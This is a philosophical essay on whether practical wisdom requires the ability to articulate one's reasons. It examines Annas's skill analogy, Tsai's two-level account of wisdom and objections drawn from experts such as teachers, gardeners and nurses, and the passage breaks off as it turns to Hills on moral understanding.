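# Whether practical wisdom requires the ability to articulate one's reasons

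## What the dispute is about

Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the ability to judge reliably how one should act in particular situations, all things considered. Philosophers since Aristotle have often distinguished it from theoretical wisdom, since a person can know a great deal about ethics and still misjudge what to say to a grieving friend. They disagree about whether someone with practical wisdom must also be able to explain her choices. Some hold that anyone who cannot say why she acts as she does has something less than practical wisdom. Others hold that people with good ethical judgment often cannot fully put it into words, as they believe is true of expert nurses and chess players.

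Most of the people in this dispute start from the skill model, the view that virtue (a settled good trait of character, such as kindness or courage) or practical wisdom is a skill or has the structure of one. Tsai, in *Wisdom*, separates three versions of it. The first, that wisdom is identical to skill, is plainly false because it would make every skill a case of wisdom. The second, that wisdom is only analogous to skill, leaves open what kind of thing wisdom is. Tsai defends the third, that wisdom is one kind of skill, the skill of living well. That skill is broader than the ability to judge single situations correctly, but he points out that writers on virtue and writers on wisdom are comparing much the same thing to skill, namely good practical reasoning.

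The skill model appeals to philosophers partly because skills are familiar and psychologists can study how people acquire them. It also makes facts about ordinary experts relevant to ethics. If a first-rate nurse or carpenter need not be able to explain her work, defenders of the model have to say whether the same is true of wise people.

The dispute is about articulacy, the ability to say what one's reasons are, to oneself or to others. Cullity's *Stupid Goodness* divides this ability into the competence to describe one's reasons and the absence of anything that blocks its use. A gagged speaker still has the competence but can't use it. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder, lose the competence but can still understand and follow instructions. Detecting a reason and describing it are therefore different skills, and the dispute is over how closely the two go together in people who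 judge well.

The articulacy requirement is the claim that people must be able to explain their choices to count as experts or as practically wise. It goes back to Plato. In the *Gorgias*, his Socrates contrasts genuine skill with a knack, an ability that people pick up by practice or imitation and cannot explain. On this view, rhetoric and cookery are knacks, while medicine is a skill because the doctor can explain what he does. Not all of Plato's contemporaries agreed. Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, recounts that Isocrates, a rival educator, thought skill came from natural talent, training by experience and some instruction, and did not require a grasp of universal principles.

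### A teacher holds back a criticism

A teacher hands back essays to a class of fourteen-year-olds. The last two pages of one boy's essay are weak, and she means to tell him so. When he comes up to her desk, something in his manner stops her. She praises the opening, which is good, and leaves the ending for later in the week.

Suppose she is right. The boy had half decided that he could not write, and criticism that morning would have convinced him. Two days later he hears the same criticism and rewrites the ending. Suppose too that she gets such things right year after year, so luck does not explain it. Cullity describes a similar case, a person who knows just what to say to defuse an awkward situation but cannot say why it works.

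A colleague who was in the room asks the teacher why she held back. The articulacy requirement has at least four versions, which differ in how much of an answer she must be able to give.

1. She can point to the feature that mattered: "It was the way he answered when I said his name."
2. She can say why it mattered here: "He'd given up on the essay already. He would have taken anything I said as proof."
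3. She can say why it would not matter in a similar case: "His sister answers like that when she's bored. With her I'd have gone ahead."
4. She can derive the choice from general principles: "Criticism is there to help someone learn, so it should wait when the learner can't use it yet. He couldn't."

Pointing to a quality requires very little of her. Cullity observes that people can refer to a quality they have no name for as "that quality", and only later, if at all, coin a word such as "Turneresque" for what several paintings share. Yet she may be unable to do even this much. When she says "He didn't seem himself", she reports her impression but doesn't identify what in the boy produced it.

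To say why the feature mattered, she has to connect it with something worth caring about, here the boy's willingness to go on writing. That begins to look like moral understanding, which means grasping why an action is right or wrong, not just knowing that it is. But a teacher could learn the phrase "he'd lost heart" on a training course and apply it to every quiet child. The contrast with the sister helps rule this out, because a teacher who can say when the same manner would not matter knows what its importance depends on, even if she can explain it only case by case.

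Deriving the choice from principles is much more demanding. Julia Annas, the best-known defender of the articulacy requirement, asks for something close to it. On her account, as Stichter reports it, experts can justify their particular decisions through a general grasp of the principles that define the skill and unify the whole field. Rules of thumb are not enough. In Aristotle's example, a doctor has found that a certain remedy helps bilious patients with a burning fever. This is general knowledge, but it covers only one class of patient and one disease. Similarly, a teacher might know a hundred truths of that kind about fourteen-year-olds without knowing any principle that unifies them.

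The four abilities do not build on one another in a strict order. The teacher may easily state the principle and say that the boy was discouraged, yet have no idea which feature of his manner led her to think so. Cullity similarly observes that a kind person can usually say that she meant to spare someone embarrassment, but may still be poor at describing why this particular remark would do it. Two writers could therefore accurately describe such a person, one as an articulate expert and the other as an inarticulate one.

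### When she explains, who explains, and what counts

The colleague asked his question after the event. Defenders of the requirement need not claim that the teacher reasoned in words while the boy stood at her desk. Stonestreet, reviewing Annas's book *Intelligent Virtue*, describes Annas's comparison with tennis, in which a practised player can act without conscious deliberation but could explain afterwards how she decided. Annas (2022) gives an everyday ethical example in *Virtuous People and Moral Reasons*. A woman on a bus sees someone bullying a child. She gets up because she sees that the child is suffering and cannot rescue himself, without needing to stop and reflect or to make herself do it.

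Evidence that experts act without deliberating therefore does not refute the requirement in this form, but evidence that they cannot explain their actions later would. However, the teacher might be reconstructing her reasons when she talks to her colleague at lunch, working from the evidence and her general beliefs about children without access to what produced her choice. Her explanation could be true or false, and she might not be able to tell which.

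The dispute also depends on who must be able to give the explanation. The teacher may only be able to say "it wasn't the moment", while the colleague watching from the back noticed the boy's flat voice and can say exactly why it mattered. Stichter points out that the requirement could be read as asking only that somebody be able to express the principles behind a skill. Annas explicitly requires the expert herself to be able to express them. John McDowell, another philosopher of virtue, asks for less. His kind person may think of a kind act simply as "the thing to do", and leave it to a more articulate and more theoretical observer to classify it as kindness. If an observer's explanation is enough, the teacher need not be able to put her reasons into words, as long as somebody can. There may also be skills for which nobody has the principles. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose model of skill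 acquisition Stichter adopts, consider the assumption that a theory underlies every skill unsupported.

The dispute is also about what counts as an explanation. Suppose the teacher answers, "Do you remember Priya, the week after her audition?" The colleague remembers and sees the point at once, though she has named no feature and stated no principle. Cullity thinks this can be a perfectly good answer, because someone who asks for a reason and gets a story or an analogy that makes him appreciate the reason's force has received all he could reasonably ask for. Someone who insists on general principles will say that the teacher still needs to state what the two pupils have in common. An expert who can offer many telling cases but no theory meets only the first of these standards, so a writer who reports that experts "cannot explain themselves" ought to say which standard they failed.

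### Three senses of "reason"

The question "What was her reason?" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the main distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason (many philosophers say "normative"), because it counts in favour of the tax whether or not it motivated the minister. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The profit is then her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acted, but it does nothing to justify the tax.

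Causes are whatever produced the action, and they can include things the agent never considered, such as a headache or the time of day. The consideration that moves an agent, what justifies the action, and what explains it can all differ, as they do in Shakespeare's Othello. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She has not been unfaithful, so the consideration that moved him could not have justified the killing. His belief that she was unfaithful explains it.

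The teacher tells her colleague, "I held back because he'd lost heart." Her statement can go wrong in one sense of "reason" while it is right in another:

- The boy had lost heart, and this did count in favour of waiting, but what moved her was a dislike of scenes. She has given a justifying reason and misreported her motive.
- She did act in the light of his discouragement, but in this version of the story he was only short of sleep. Her report of her motive is true, and the justification fails because its supposed fact is false. She is in Othello's position, with less at stake.
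- He had lost heart and she waited for that reason, but she is mistaken about how she came to notice it. She thinks it was his slumped shoulders. In fact she would have reacted the same way had he stood up straight, because what reached her was a short delay before he spoke.

Philosophers dispute how motivating reasons and causes are related. Someone who vacuums the house early may know both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of these considerations. Cases like this were central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that the reasons people act on cause what they do. He took those reasons to be mental states, a desire paired with a belief. That is now a minority view, in part because people who deliberate mostly think about the world and seldom about their own beliefs. Othello, for example, broods on what Desdemona has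 done. Annas finds the usual division into normative and motivating reasons unhelpful for virtue, because in her view nobody can understand a virtue without looking at how it develops, and intelligence and motivation grow together in that development.

Even so, the articulacy requirement varies considerably with what "reason" means. If the teacher only has to give a justifying reason, she can pass by finding a good one, even if it first occurs to her that evening. If she has to state her motivating reason, she must also know which reason she acted on. If the requirement is to list the causes of one's action, almost nobody would pass, since people respond to much that they cannot describe. Cullity gives the example of faces. Most of us recognise a friend at once but would struggle to describe the features we rely on.

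### Who stands where, and what depends on it

Annas holds that practically wise people can explain their choices. In *Virtue as a Skill* (1995) she contrasts the ancient theories she draws on with modern ones, such as Alasdair MacIntyre's, that place less weight on intellectual justification. The Dreyfus brothers and Stichter hold that experts, including ethical experts, often know how to act without being able to say why. Tsai and Cullity each try to keep part of both views. Tsai thinks wisdom has two levels, a practical skill of living and a second skill of explaining the first. Cullity thinks people can respond well to moral reasons they cannot state, but that the ability to state them is worth aspiring to.

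The dispute matters partly because it affects whom we should trust. A chess master who can say only that he saw the right move keeps his reputation as long as he keeps winning, as Stichter remarks, but morality has no such simple test of success. A parent who doubts the teacher cannot check how the morning would have gone if she had left the criticism in. He will want her reasons, and how much they should reassure him depends on whether people who judge well can usually give reasons. Cullity sees considerations on both sides. Psychologists have found that plainly irrelevant factors influence moral judgments, so anyone who cannot say what supports her view has some cause to doubt it. But a decent person who has been confused by a cleverer talker may still do better to trust her own judgment than his arguments.

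The teacher might also owe the parent an explanation, however good the teacher's judgment was. Cullity imagines a man who has to block a neighbour's driveway in an emergency. The man gives notice, apologises and offers compensation, but never thinks to say why he is doing it. He has weighed the emergency correctly but failed to treat the neighbour with respect. Stichter, who rejects the articulacy requirement, agrees that people have good grounds to ask one another for justifications in ethics. He denies only that being able to give them is part of knowing how to act.

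The dispute also affects how a new teacher should learn the job. Annas describes the rules that beginners follow as "training wheels", which learners discard once they understand the reasons behind what they were told to do. On this view, an experienced teacher should be able to pass on much of her judgment by explaining it. If her judgment is instead a sensitivity she cannot put into words, the trainee will need long practice, and explanation will help less. Stichter notes that many experts who perform well are not especially good at teaching others.

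If someone asks a language model whether to hold back a criticism, and then asks why, it will usually generate a fluent answer that names a feature of the situation, gives its importance, draws a contrast and cites a principle. Unlike the teacher, who might have good judgment but be unable to explain it, the model can produce such explanations easily whether its advice is good or bad. Researchers dispute how far these explanations match what produced the advice. An explanation may give an excellent reason for the advice and still be wrong about what caused it.

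## The case that wise people can explain their choices

In the *Gorgias*, Plato's Socrates questions orators who can win over an assembly on almost any subject without knowledge of it, and he says they have only a knack, not a skill. Julia Annas bases her argument that wise people must be able to explain their choices on this distinction. She thinks a wise person is more like a good doctor than a good orator, because the wise person understands what they are doing and can tell others why.

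### Skill and knack in the *Gorgias*

Socrates' favourite example compares a pastry cook with a doctor who prescribes a diet. The doctor has studied the body and the causes of what he does to it, so he can give an account (*logos*) of each step. The cook can reliably produce what people like, but only by remembering what usually happens. A jury of children would still vote for the cook. Bloomfield, another philosopher who models virtue on skill, reads the argument about rhetoric the same way, as saying that rhetoric is not a skill because it has no underlying *logos*, or theoretical structure.

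Plato's orator can speak at length, but he cannot explain why his speeches work or whether it is good for his listeners to believe him. The articulacy that interests Plato is the ability to explain one's own practice, which a person can lack even if he is eloquent about everything else.

Socrates also complains that cookery aims at pleasure, while medicine aims at health. This complaint is independent of the one that cookery cannot give an account of what it does. A chef who had studied appetite could explain exactly why his customers order a second helping and still be aiming at their pleasure. A village healer could care only for her patients' health and rely entirely on remembered cases. Only the complaint about the missing account bears on articulacy, so part of the low opinion of orators that readers take from the dialogue is no evidence for Annas's view.

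Cooks, too, can probably explain what they do. Stichter reports that Bloomfield supports the opposite view with a newspaper profile of a respected chef, who describes following a feeling in the middle of his body. But the journalist mentions the feeling to explain why the chef wanders in search of new experience, so he may still know the reasons behind his cooking, such as why a sauce splits.

Medicine was also a disputed example among the Greeks, as Stichter explains, drawing on the historian D. S. Hutchinson. Some Hippocratic doctors held that nobody could prescribe for a human body without a comprehensive knowledge of the universe, and Plato agreed. *On Ancient Medicine* replied that doctors had made their progress by trial and error, without deep theories. Polus, one of Socrates' opponents in the *Gorgias*, takes a similar view of skill in general. Hutchinson adds that Plato later thought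 less of medicine, as he came to prefer mathematical precision. A doctor who relied on trial and error could still tell a student that a diet had helped the last ten patients with the same fever. That is a good reason to prescribe the diet, but it does not explain why it works.

### Three marks of a genuine skill

Annas takes from the Socratic dialogues three features that distinguish a genuine skill from a knack. Stichter describes them, drawing on Annas's work from the 1990s.

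An expert has learned her skill, so she should be able to teach it to someone else. Teaching it involves more than letting the learner watch, which would be enough to pass on a knack.

The expert has a unified grasp of the field. In Plato's *Ion*, a professional reciter of poetry claims to be an expert on Homer but to have little to say about any other poet. Most of us would say that he knows part of his subject. Socrates concludes that he has no skill in poetry at all, because anyone who understood the principles of poetry could apply them to other poets. Annas accepts this conclusion, though she admits it will surprise people. By the same reasoning, nobody can be an expert at repairing only Toyotas. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objected, as Stichter reports, that a heart surgeon is surely an expert even though she is not qualified to perform many other operations. A defender could answer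 that she knows the same anatomy and physiology as every other surgeon and lacks only the practice. That seems right, but it means that a grasp of the principles is not enough to make someone competent across a field.

Finally, the expert can explain particular decisions. The three marks support one another, since the expert teaches the same principles that unify the field and cites them when asked to justify a decision.

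This standard is severe when applied to ethics. A teacher who handles discouraged pupils very well but treats her colleagues badly would be in Ion's position, with no part of the skill. Annas comes close to accepting this. As Stonestreet explains, Annas holds in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that nobody can truly have one virtue without the others, because all of them draw on a practical intelligence that covers the whole of a life. Ordinary skills are different, since a person can learn tennis without learning the piano. Stonestreet is sympathetic but wants more detail. Her generosity to her students, in the form of long comments on their papers, competes with her generosity to her son, who would like another bedtime story. Annas denies that developing a virtue means getting better at weighing such partial claims and then deciding "on obscure grounds". A wise parent should then have clear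 grounds for choosing, and it would help to know what they are in a case like this.

Annas set the standard so high because of her view of ethics. In *The Morality of Happiness* (1993), in a passage Stichter quotes, she says the skill analogy separates ancient ethics from modern accounts of virtue as a sensitivity to particular cases that nobody can generalise. She thought it brought the ancients closer to modern theorists who ask people to find a unified basis for their separate moral judgments. She was always interested in plumbers and doctors for what they could show about the demands of ethics, and she says the same of Socrates.

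### Why a learner needs reasons

Stichter complained in 2007 that Annas assumed without argument that some skills have this intellectual structure. In *Practical Expertise* (2012), Annas gives an argument that starts from how people learn.

Annas thinks that learning a practical skill involves both the need to learn and the drive to aspire. A beginner needs to learn because she lacks something that other people have, and she starts by copying them. The drive to aspire has three parts: the learner has to understand what in her teacher's performance is worth copying, become able to do it for herself, and keep trying to do it better. A piano student who copies everything ends up impersonating the teacher, mannerisms included. Tying shoelaces, by contrast, isn't complex enough to need understanding, so picking up the habits of whoever taught us does no harm. With a skill, the drive to improve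 never quite disappears, and Annas points out that expert golfers and flautists go on practising.

Her main example is an apprentice who has to learn why a pipe goes this way and not that way. To fill in the details, suppose the plumber runs the pipe along the left-hand wall because the right-hand wall faces the street and gets cold enough to freeze it. If the apprentice has learned only "along the left", he will put the pipe where it could freeze in the next house, where the cold wall is on the left. If he knows the reason, he can check which wall is cold himself.

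Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A skilled person has to act well in situations that differ from those in which she learned.
2. A learner who only copies cannot do so, because she will repeat what suited the old situation and does not suit the new one.
3. To act well in the new situation, she has to grasp why her teacher acted as he did.
4. In any activity above a certain level of complexity, she gets that grasp only if somebody gives her reasons.
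5. People who have learned a skill can pass it on to others, so an expert must be able to give reasons as well as follow them.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 is plausible too, but much depends on what "grasp" means. An apprentice who has worked in forty houses may avoid cold walls without ever having put the reason into words, even to himself. If that counts as grasping why, step 3 holds but no longer helps show that wise people can explain their choices. If grasping why means being able to say why, step 3 already assumes the conclusion.

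Step 4 is the weakest. Annas supports it by observing that a learner can fix on any number of irrelevant features of what the teacher does. This is true of one demonstration, but less clearly true of forty in different houses, with the plumber saying "not there" after each mistake, because variety and correction also narrow down what matters. Reasons surely speed up learning, which may be decisive in dangerous work, but this makes them the best way to learn without making them the only way. Nobody gave reasons to the first person who laid pipes well, either. Annas could reply that this person must have reasoned the matter out for herself. Perhaps she did, but *On Ancient Medicine* would suggest that she tried things and remembered what worked.

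Step 5 moves from learners to experts, but someone may no longer be able to state at fifty a reason she followed at twenty. Annas replies that an expert's early thoughts about what to do have "effaced themselves" without vanishing, and that they return when she meets an unusually stubborn problem and especially when she has to teach. Psychologists can test this claim about what experts remember. The step also doesn't require every expert to be able to teach. A trade survives if enough of its members can explain it, and the rest may learn from them without ever explaining it themselves. Tsai agrees with Annas that expertise requires articulacy, but is not persuaded by her argument and offers a different one.

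### From principles to reasons

Annas asks for a weaker form of articulacy in 2011 and 2012 than she did in the 1990s. According to her abstract of *Virtue as a Skill*, philosophers who treat virtue as a skill want the virtuous person to reflect on her practices, extract the principles they depend on and give a justification when one is needed. In *Practical Expertise*, the learner has to grasp what Annas calls the point of the activity, which may be just its obvious aim but may also involve rules or principles. She now says that expertise implies "some degree of articulacy", and that this is a matter of degree because some people teach better than others. *Intelligent Virtue* uses similar language. The blogger David MacIver (2021), in *Revisiting Intelligent Virtue*, quotes her as saying that virtue involves a need for the "articulate conveying of reasons why what is done is done", and that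 people acquire it by giving and receiving reasons, not through "the non-rational picking up of a knack".

The example of the teacher who held back her criticism of the boy's essay shows how much the account has changed. The earlier version would require her to derive her decision from a general principle, which is the most demanding of the four answers her colleague might want. Even that might not be enough, because the principle should also fit her other beliefs about teaching.

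On the later account, she need only be able to explain the decision well enough for a trainee to make such decisions alone. Pointing to the boy's tone of voice would not be enough, since the trainee would then spare every pupil who sounded like that. She would have to say why the tone mattered in his case and why it would not have stopped her with his sister. The later requirement therefore falls in the middle of the range, because she must explain why a feature matters and how the case differs from a similar one, but she does not need a theory.

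That may hold only for experts in general. Annas also says that the more complex an activity is, the more there is to understanding its point, and living well is about as complex as any activity. If the wise person must also see how all the virtues fit together, she may need something much like the old unified grasp. Annas clearly weakened the requirement for experts such as plumbers and pianists, but it is harder to say whether she weakened it for the wise.

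### The gardener and the athlete

People who resist the requirement usually mention gardeners. A gardener with forty years' experience moves a shrub two metres, and it thrives. When asked why she moved it, she says that it looked unhappy. The other standard example is athletes, some of whom perform brilliantly but are no use as coaches. Annas herself adds an imaginary plumber who says he learned the trade by watching old Joe, without explicit teaching or general principles.

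In the 1990s she largely conceded such cases. She wrote in 1993 that gardeners can have expertise they cannot articulate, but that such skills are "simply examples of skills which are in this respect not like virtue". Two years later she granted that the demand for an account is "likely to be quite false of a number of examples of actual skills". She thought this did not matter, because Socrates was interested in an intellectual structure that some skills have, and virtue needs to resemble only those. In *Practical Expertise* she concedes less, arguing that many of the supposed counterexamples are really cases of natural talent, or of mastering technical matters that the skill requires. She also points out that people now use "skill" very broadly, for anything from social graces to tying shoelaces.

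Stichter, whose own counterexamples come mainly from nursing and chess, objects that if Annas dismisses every inarticulate skill as not the genuine kind, no example could count against her. This charge of circularity is fair against one use of the analogy between virtue and skill. Suppose someone argues that virtue requires articulacy because virtue is like a skill and skills require articulacy. The example of the gardener shows that some skills do not. If the arguer replies that virtue is like only the articulate skills, she must already know that virtue requires articulacy to choose which skills to compare it with, so the comparison no longer supports her conclusion.

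But Annas's replies from the 1990s make most sense if her analogy with articulate skills illustrates a view of virtue that she holds on other grounds. We expect doctors to give reasons, which shows that philosophers did not invent the demand. Using the analogy this way is not circular, but she then needs an ethical argument that virtue is like medicine in this respect and not like gardening.

*Intelligent Virtue* contains the material for such an argument. We learn our first virtues from parents and neighbours, who may be dishonest or jingoistic, before we can judge what we are being taught. Annas says, in a passage MacIver quotes, that becoming virtuous means being pulled away from the contexts we started in. Someone who has only absorbed her family's idea of loyalty has little basis for objecting when they protect a thief. If she can ask what loyalty is for, she may see that it does not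 require her to lie. Gardeners have less need to ask such questions, because they can see that a traditional method is bad when their shrubs die. This seems to me a better argument than the one from plumbing, but it shows only that people need to be able to question what they were taught, not that they must be able to explain every good decision they make.

The work of 2011 and 2012 also offers a way out of the circle. Annas can identify the relevant skills by the need to learn and the drive to aspire, without mentioning articulacy, and then argue that all such skills are conveyed through reasons. This gives the claim content, so the gardener could again be a counterexample. Suppose that she learned from an older gardener, copied his pruning and dropped his superstitions, took over a garden with different soil and made it flourish, and is still trying to improve. Her years of slow learning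 make natural talent an unlikely explanation, and deciding where a shrub will thrive is central to gardening, not a technical preliminary to it. She is a counterexample if she cannot say anything about why she moved the shrub, but not if she can say that the leaves were pale and the spot had become shady since the fence went up. Only a closer look at actual gardeners could show how many there are of each sort.

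Annas appeals to everyday reactions. She says we soon lose confidence in a plumber or mechanic who can explain nothing about the repair, and conclude that he does not know what he is doing. No doubt we do, but a customer usually cannot inspect the pipe behind the wall, so the explanation is the only evidence she has. If his repairs have held for ten years, she will probably not mind that he cannot explain them. Her loss of confidence shows how we judge expertise when we cannot check results, which is different from what expertise consists in.

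Annas makes a larger concession, perhaps without intending to. When an expert performer can say nothing helpful about how to do what she does, Annas thinks we infer either that the performance was really talent or routine, or that the performer "is not good at articulating what she knows". We do not, she says, infer that there is nothing to articulate. But the second possibility describes an expert who cannot articulate what she knows, which is hard to reconcile with Annas's statement a page earlier that whether a mechanic is an expert "is settled by whether he can give reasons". Annas can still claim that an expert's knowledge contains reasons that somebody could put into words, but many of those who bring up the gardener could accept that.

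### Skill and habit

Even if Annas can answer the gardener example, her argument depends on skill being different from habit. Both take practice and lead to quick action without deliberation. If a pianist's fingers move as automatically as a commuter's hands on the wheel, it is hard to see how her playing involves an ability to give reasons.

Annas contrasts skill with routine, using her own commute as an example of routine. When she first drove to her university parking garage, she thought about the route, balancing directness against traffic. Now she drives it without thinking. Anyone with such a routine may set out for somewhere else and end up at the garage, or arrive at an entrance she knows is closed, because her decision to do something different didn't change the routine. A pianist who decides to play a movement more romantically than usual will play it that way unless her expertise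 fails her. Annas also draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who found that people enjoy activities that absorb them and give them feedback on what they do. Skilled playing can be like that, unlike driving to the garage. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, thinks Annas has made a real advance by explaining how an agent's intelligence can guide a habituated action as she performs it, without her having to think through each step again.

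The objection is that Annas's two claims about skill do not fit together. She says that skilled action is immediate, with no reasoning between seeing the situation and responding to it, and that the person acting has reasons and can state them. If the reasons are at work while the pianist plays, the action seems less immediate than Annas claims. If they are not, it is unclear how the pianist's playing differs from habit. Annas would say that the thoughts that went into learning the piece now "inform" the playing. But thoughts about traffic also went into learning the route, so a history of thinking does not separate the two cases. The pianist's ability to recover her reasons afterwards does not help much either, because it shows what she can do when someone asks, not what made her playing intelligent at the time. Hasselberger (2017), in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, also thinks that skill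 models face a puzzle because much skilled and virtuous action happens without deliberation, and he counts Annas's account among those that fail to solve it.

The driving example also separates habit from skill less clearly than Annas needs. Her routine driver still stops at red lights, keeps to the right speed and is careful around dangerous drivers. Annas says outright that the driving is not mindless, and elsewhere in the chapter she lists driving among the things people learn to do better. Within the same commute, her driver seems to follow the route out of habit but use skill in handling the car.

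I think her best reply is to drop the appeal to history and rely on control. The pianist's playing changes when she changes her mind, while the driver's route may stay the same when he changes his. This difference is real and holds at the moment of action, but it has no obvious connection with giving reasons. A pianist could decide to play the slow movement more tenderly and succeed, yet be unable to say what she had changed or why it was better. This kind of control shows that skill is intelligent, but an expert can have it without being able to explain her choices.

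Another explanation of what makes skill intelligent causes trouble for the whole analogy. Aristotle distinguished powers that can produce only one kind of result from rational capacities, which can produce opposite results. Fire can only heat, but a doctor's knowledge enables her either to cure a patient or to poison him, so her choice has to settle which she does. On this view, a skilled action is intelligent because the agent controls a capacity that she could have used to opposite effect. A piano teacher can play a passage badly on purpose to show a pupil the mistake, and this counts in favour of her skill. Justice is different, because someone who cheats a customer on purpose is not exercising justice.

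If that is what makes skills intelligent, virtues must be intelligent in some other way, and facts about experts would tell us less about wise people than either side has assumed. Annas has always allowed that some aspects of virtue have no counterpart in skill. But she could not treat this as one more limited difference, because she compared virtue to skill to explain how virtue is intelligent.

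## Arguments from success and from understanding

Tsai argues that people who can explain their practice succeed in more kinds of situation, and that moral mistakes are serious enough to make this ability a requirement of practical wisdom. Unlike Annas's argument for the articulacy requirement, his does not depend on how experts learn. The work of Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests another argument. She thinks that being able to explain why an action is right is part of understanding why it is right. On this view, if wise people understand why their choices are right, they can explain them, whether or not this ability helps them choose well.

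### A skill and a second skill that explains it

On Tsai's account, a wise person has a practical skill of living and a second skill concerned with the first. The teacher who held back her criticism used the first skill when she praised the opening of the boy's essay. She would use the second if she told a trainee why her approach worked, or why reading the good paragraph aloud to the class would have gone badly. Tsai counts explaining why something would fail as part of the second skill, which therefore includes assessing risks.

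People can be able to explain how to do something without being able to do it. Tsai imagines someone who knows every fact about swimming that Michael Phelps knows, and might teach it very well, but sinks when he gets into the water. Tsai thinks that wisdom, like swimming, requires reliable success, in this case at acting and living well. The dispute is about whether someone who lives well but cannot explain how is wise.

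Tsai ranks dispositions by the variety of situations in which they lead to success, to show what a person lacks if she cannot explain her skill. He takes his terms from Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. A habit, such as always praising a pupil before criticising, is a single-track disposition because it produces the same response each time. A skill is a multi-track disposition because people exercise it in indefinitely many ways. A teacher who reads each pupil's manner and varies what she says has such a skill even if she cannot explain what she does, but Tsai thinks it will bring her success only in a limited variety of situations. He thinks she will succeed in a greater variety if she can also explain what she does, so he ranks articulate skill highest.

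Tsai discusses two kinds of situation in which articulacy makes this difference. In one kind, the expert needs a new pattern of response. Suppose the school starts returning essays through a website, so the teacher no longer sees the boy when he gets his marks. If all she has is a sensitivity to faces and voices, she can no longer tell when to wait. If she can say that she waits when a pupil would take criticism as proof that he cannot write, she can look for other signs that he would, such as three drafts started and deleted.

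In other situations, the expert needs to judge how likely she is to fail. For example, a new girl from abroad looks at the floor whenever the teacher speaks to her. A teacher who knows that she judges pupils by their manner can work out that she may be wrong about this girl, because she does not know what looking at the floor means where the girl grew up. A teacher who does not know this about herself, but is just as good with the pupils she is used to, might trust her impression and misjudge the girl.

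Tsai then appeals to the seriousness of morality. Nobody suffers much if a gardener can work with only one kind of soil, but people who judge badly in ethics hurt others. He concludes that ethical expertise requires articulacy. The argument is partly a reply to Stichter, who accepts the demand for justifications in ethics but distinguishes it from knowing how to act. If articulacy makes ethical experts more successful, Tsai can say that it is part of their expertise and not just something they owe to others.

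### From helpful to necessary

Many things help people judge well without being part of the skill. A teacher judges pupils better after a night's sleep or with an observant colleague in the room, but neither is a condition of being an expert teacher. Tsai needs a reason to treat articulacy differently, and he appeals to the seriousness of morality.

The seriousness of morality bears on where to set the standard for ethical expertise, but not on how well inarticulate people judge or how much they would gain by explaining themselves. Whether ethical experts need articulacy depends on all three. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an expert in an ordinary craft has to succeed in 70 situations out of 100, and the seriousness of morality raises the standard to 90. If the best judges who cannot explain themselves succeed in 80, and articulacy would take them to 92, they need it to be experts.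 If they already succeed in 91, they are experts without it. If articulacy would take them only from 80 to 85, there are no ethical experts, articulate or not.

Handling more kinds of situation also does not guarantee making fewer mistakes. A village priest who has known his parishioners since they were baptised might be lost in a city. A counsellor who moves between cities and can explain her methods handles more kinds of people than he does. She may still give bad advice more often, because he hardly ever meets a case outside his range. Tsai's ranking puts her disposition above his, but most people would be reluctant to say that she is wise and he is not.

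A defender of Tsai could reply that we should not wait to see how often a person fails when her failures harm other people. Anyone who takes morality seriously will want every safeguard she can reasonably get, and learning to explain her judgments is one of them. This is a good reason to become more articulate, but it makes articulacy something a conscientious person ought to acquire, which is close to what Stichter already believes. To reach a stronger conclusion than Stichter's, the defender would have to add that taking due care is part of succeeding in ethics, so that someone who reaches the right decision without it has not fully succeeded. That is plausible for a surgeon or a judge. But even if due care is part of success, the priest might take it by asking a friend to check his judgment.

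Tsai (2023), in *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, gives the second skill a smaller role than the word "requires" suggests. He divides knowing how to live well into a core, which is the practical disposition directly responsible for reliable success, and a supplementary part. The intellectual skills are supplementary because they help people acquire the core and extend it to new situations. But he also says that the wise person must know facts such as what her most important goal is and what threatens it, and he treats this knowledge as coming from the second skill.

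These claims are consistent if nobody could build or extend the core without the second skill. But then the skill is needed to develop the core without being part of it, just as a builder may need scaffolding to put up a wall. Ryle says he could not have learned the breast stroke without understanding his lessons, but he does not have to recite them when he swims. Even as a learner, he needed only to understand someone else's words, which is easier than explaining the stroke himself.

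Tsai's requirement may also lead to a regress. Explaining a practice well is itself a complex skill, and some people are experts at it. If every expert needed a further skill of explaining her expertise, an expert explainer would need to be able to explain how she explains, and so on without end. Tsai can stop the regress by applying the requirement only to practical skills. But he would then be admitting that people can be expert at something as complex as explanation without being able to say how they do it, and he would need to explain why living well is different.

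### Words and warnings

Noticing a danger and being able to explain it are separate abilities, and a person can have either without the other. Suppose a guide stops at the edge of a frozen lake and turns her party back because she doesn't like the ice, though she cannot say what is wrong with it. One of the party, who has written a leaflet on ice safety and could list six signs of danger, has already walked twenty metres out. Only the guide has assessed the risk. People avoid falling in by noticing that something is wrong, whether or not they can explain it.

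The same goes for much of what Tsai credits to articulacy. The teacher might simply feel less sure of herself than usual when she looks at the new girl. If she has that feeling whenever her judgment is unreliable, and only then, it protects her pupils as well as an explanation would. Tsai makes a strong case that experts need some way of detecting their own errors, but a weaker case that they need to do it in words.

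Words still have advantages over a feeling. Something has to set off a warning feeling, and the website removed whatever used to set off the teacher's. She can ask herself "How would I know if he'd given up?" only if she has some idea that she looks for signs of giving up. Words also let other people correct her. If she tells a colleague that the new girl keeps looking at the floor, he can tell her that the girl was brought up to do this out of respect, which he couldn't do if she said only that the girl seemed sulky.

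But these advantages require little articulacy. The colleague can correct the teacher once the teacher points to the feature that struck her. To cope with the website, the teacher must also know why the feature mattered. She never has to state the principles behind her skill, which is what Tsai says the articulate expert can do.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills came to the subject through a puzzle about trust. You may take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to rely only on her word that eating them is wrong, even if she is right and you would gain knowledge by trusting her. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains that you would still lack moral understanding.

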